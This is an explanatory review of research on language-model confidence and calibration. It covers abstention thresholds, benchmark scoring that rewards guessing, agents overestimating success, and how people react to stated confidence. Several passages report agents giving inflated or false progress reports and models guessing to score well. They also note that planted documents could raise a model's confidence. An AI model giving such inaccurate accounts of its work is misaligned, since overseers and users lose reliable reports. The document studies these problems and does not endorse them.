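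In the fourth phase, GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious: when its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma barely reacted to the same instruction, declining fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Whether the threshold had any effect therefore depended largely on the wording.

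If context can shift this signal without good reason, it can change what a model does as well as the confidence it reports. Invented latitudes that raise a model's confidence in New York to 0.95 could also make it less likely to decline, run a search or ask a person. Whoever writes a web page would then have some influence over whether the model checks it. This is an inference, since the researchers changed hidden states directly and used multiple-choice questions without reasoning. A more direct test would add misleading documents in the second phase and check whether the model's rate of declining falls by as much as the change in its confidence predicts.

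### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, but it can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. They expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once.

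Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers want high scores on popular tests, and most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

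Their proposal is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Declining still earns 0. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The table shows the result for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated threshold | Points lost if wrong | Average score for answering | Better choice |
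|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.2 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −2.0 | Decline |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues want this scoring used in the tests that already dominate public rankings. Adding a few tests for made-up answers would have little effect while many others reward guessing. They also want the threshold stated, because a single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it declines to answer. If the penalty were hidden, its size would determine whether a cautious or a bold model scored higher.

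Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme has limits. It treats harmless and dangerous errors alike, and it gives no credit for a hedged answer or a useful question to the user. It works poorly for long answers, which can contain both true and false claims. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, because how much harm an error does depends on the user and the task.

A more basic objection is that the rule works only if the model estimates p well. Suppose a false document raises a model's confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 while its real chance of being right falls to 0.3. At a threshold of 75%, the model will follow the rule, answer, and lose 1.8 points on average. The new scoring would discourage this only if the test included false documents. Gemma's reaction to the threshold prompt also suggests that a model may not apply such a rule as written. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether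 existing models would.

Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When the search finds no clear answer, a guess still scores better than "I don't know" under the usual grading.

### Uncertainty in interactive systems

An agent is a model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its actions, their results and often its comments become part of the context for the next step, so an early misjudgment can influence later judgments.

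Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual way of measuring uncertainty is poorly suited to interactive systems. It separates epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. But researchers define these terms in conflicting ways. Suppose a model has concluded that an event's probability is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero if it means how many there are.

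The same uncertainty can also change category during a conversation. When a user asks for the release date of the first Harry Potter film without naming a country, the question has several right answers, and the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If the chatbot can ask which country the user means, it can reduce the uncertainty, which then looks epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore want research to focus on how a system should respond to its uncertainty, including how to detect when a request lacks necessary details, choose good follow-up questions, and explain which answers remain possible and why.

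They accept that numbers are better when another program must act on the uncertainty, because a program can easily compare a number with a threshold. This exception covers much of what agents do, since an agent working alone often has to decide whether to continue, start again or call a person, and a confidence score could guide that decision.

A test of an agent's confidence has to compare it with the outcome of the whole task, because scores for individual steps aren't enough. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the task, it will succeed only 36% of the time. But real agents can repair earlier mistakes, so multiplying the scores may give too low an estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that whether a step achieved its goal may depend on what happens later.

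### Agents' confidence in their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success from either the unfinished work or the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | From finished code |
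|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

GPT's and Gemini's estimates fell closer to their actual success rates, but they were little help in identifying failures. Average confidence fell about equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and the two averages stayed within 5 points of each other.

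The higher estimates at the end may come from the change in context. The agent that reviewed the finished code saw a complete and plausible solution, but not the false starts that preceded it. In one task where the code failed, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and named a specific risk, while an agent that saw the finished code estimated 82%.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction reduced confidence in good and bad code by about the same amount, so a simple recalibration worked better. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on bad code, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

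On another set of programming tasks, by contrast, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked. In this study the working model gave its own estimate after each use of a tool, which may explain the difference, though the models and tasks also differed.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether a record of past failures helps models decide which tasks to accept. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. Models could see earlier contracts and their outcomes in the context. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many. The models' choices were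 roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. This is further evidence that miscalibrated confidence leads to bad decisions, at least when a model has to state its confidence before it decides.

An agent's confidence can predict success better at the end of a search task than midway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, as research agents that answered hard questions by searching the web. The confidence the models stated at the last step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the measures tested was above 0.60.

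Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, the agent gave up one line of search and tried another at least once in 87% of runs. Confidence in an abandoned idea is poor evidence about the final answer. After the last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to run the task again. The much weaker results for finished code suggest that this advice may not apply to programming. A reviewer who can't run the code has less evidence than a searcher who has found a page confirming the answer.

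Newer models have similar problems. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 simulated household tasks. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the agent drop an object. At each step, the agent reported its progress and how confident it was of finishing, and these reports stayed in its context.

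Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. One model saw that its hand was empty and inferred that it had eaten the bread, when the bread was on the floor. After such false reports of progress, all eight models became more confident in their forecasts of the final result, though less so than after true reports. When a model also changed its forecast at that point, the predicted completion rose by 31 points on average and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points.

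This is consistent with early errors in the context causing later ones. But a single misreading of the scene could have produced both the false report and the higher confidence. Deleting the false report from the context and asking again would show how much the report raises confidence.

Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B for matching its confidence at each step to the outcome of the whole task. On simulated household tasks, this training cut ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it would probably fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which it would need to do to decide whether to start again.

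### What people do with expressed confidence

Users of a chatbot normally see only its text, so they have to judge its reliability from the way it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this in experiments with 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

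The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants' estimates were mostly too high. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to more reliable answers might well trust the models too much in such a test, and the gap could be smaller in ordinary use.

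In a second experiment, the answers began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and the explanations varied in length. Participants trusted answers less when the phrase expressed doubt. They trusted answers with longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase and the answer.

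Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

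Showing people a model's confidence can do harm if that confidence is too high. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people to answer yes-or-no questions that required reasoning and to estimate the chance that their answers were right. On average, participants overestimated that chance by about 4 percentage points. They then saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, with or without the model's stated confidence, and could revise their own.

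Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence by more. Overconfidence increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer, and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Adding the confidence score didn't significantly improve accuracy. The effects came from people who had been unsure at first, while those who had been confident hardly changed.

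The two studies showed people confidence of different quality. Steyvers and colleagues matched the phrases to token probabilities that were fairly informative, while Sun and colleagues showed percentages from models that were overconfident by at least 20%. Expressed confidence can therefore help people only to the extent that it is accurate in the context where they see it. If a false document makes a model more confident, a chatbot that reports that confidence accurately will pass the error on to its users.

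### What developers should report

A single calibration score doesn't show whether a confidence measure will work in a new context. A developer who publishes such a score, or sets a threshold with it, should report:

- the model version, the confidence measure, the exact elicitation prompt and the sampling temperature;
- the kinds of context tested, such as questions alone, supporting documents, irrelevant or false documents, objections from users and long conversations;
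- the number of questions, accuracy, average confidence, AUROC and share of refusals in each kind of context;
- the number of right and wrong answers above the threshold in each, and the mix of contexts behind any pooled figure;
- the kinds of context that the product will meet but that the developer hasn't tested.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls for calibrating confidence separately at each checkpoint, using only the tasks still running at that point. If an agent finishes its easy tasks within ten steps, only hard ones remain at step 20. Confidence that was right on average at the start could then be too high for the remaining tasks, even if nothing has gone wrong in them. Developers should therefore also report how many tasks reached each checkpoint.

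If people will see the score, the developer should test it with them too, and report their accuracy and confidence with and without it.
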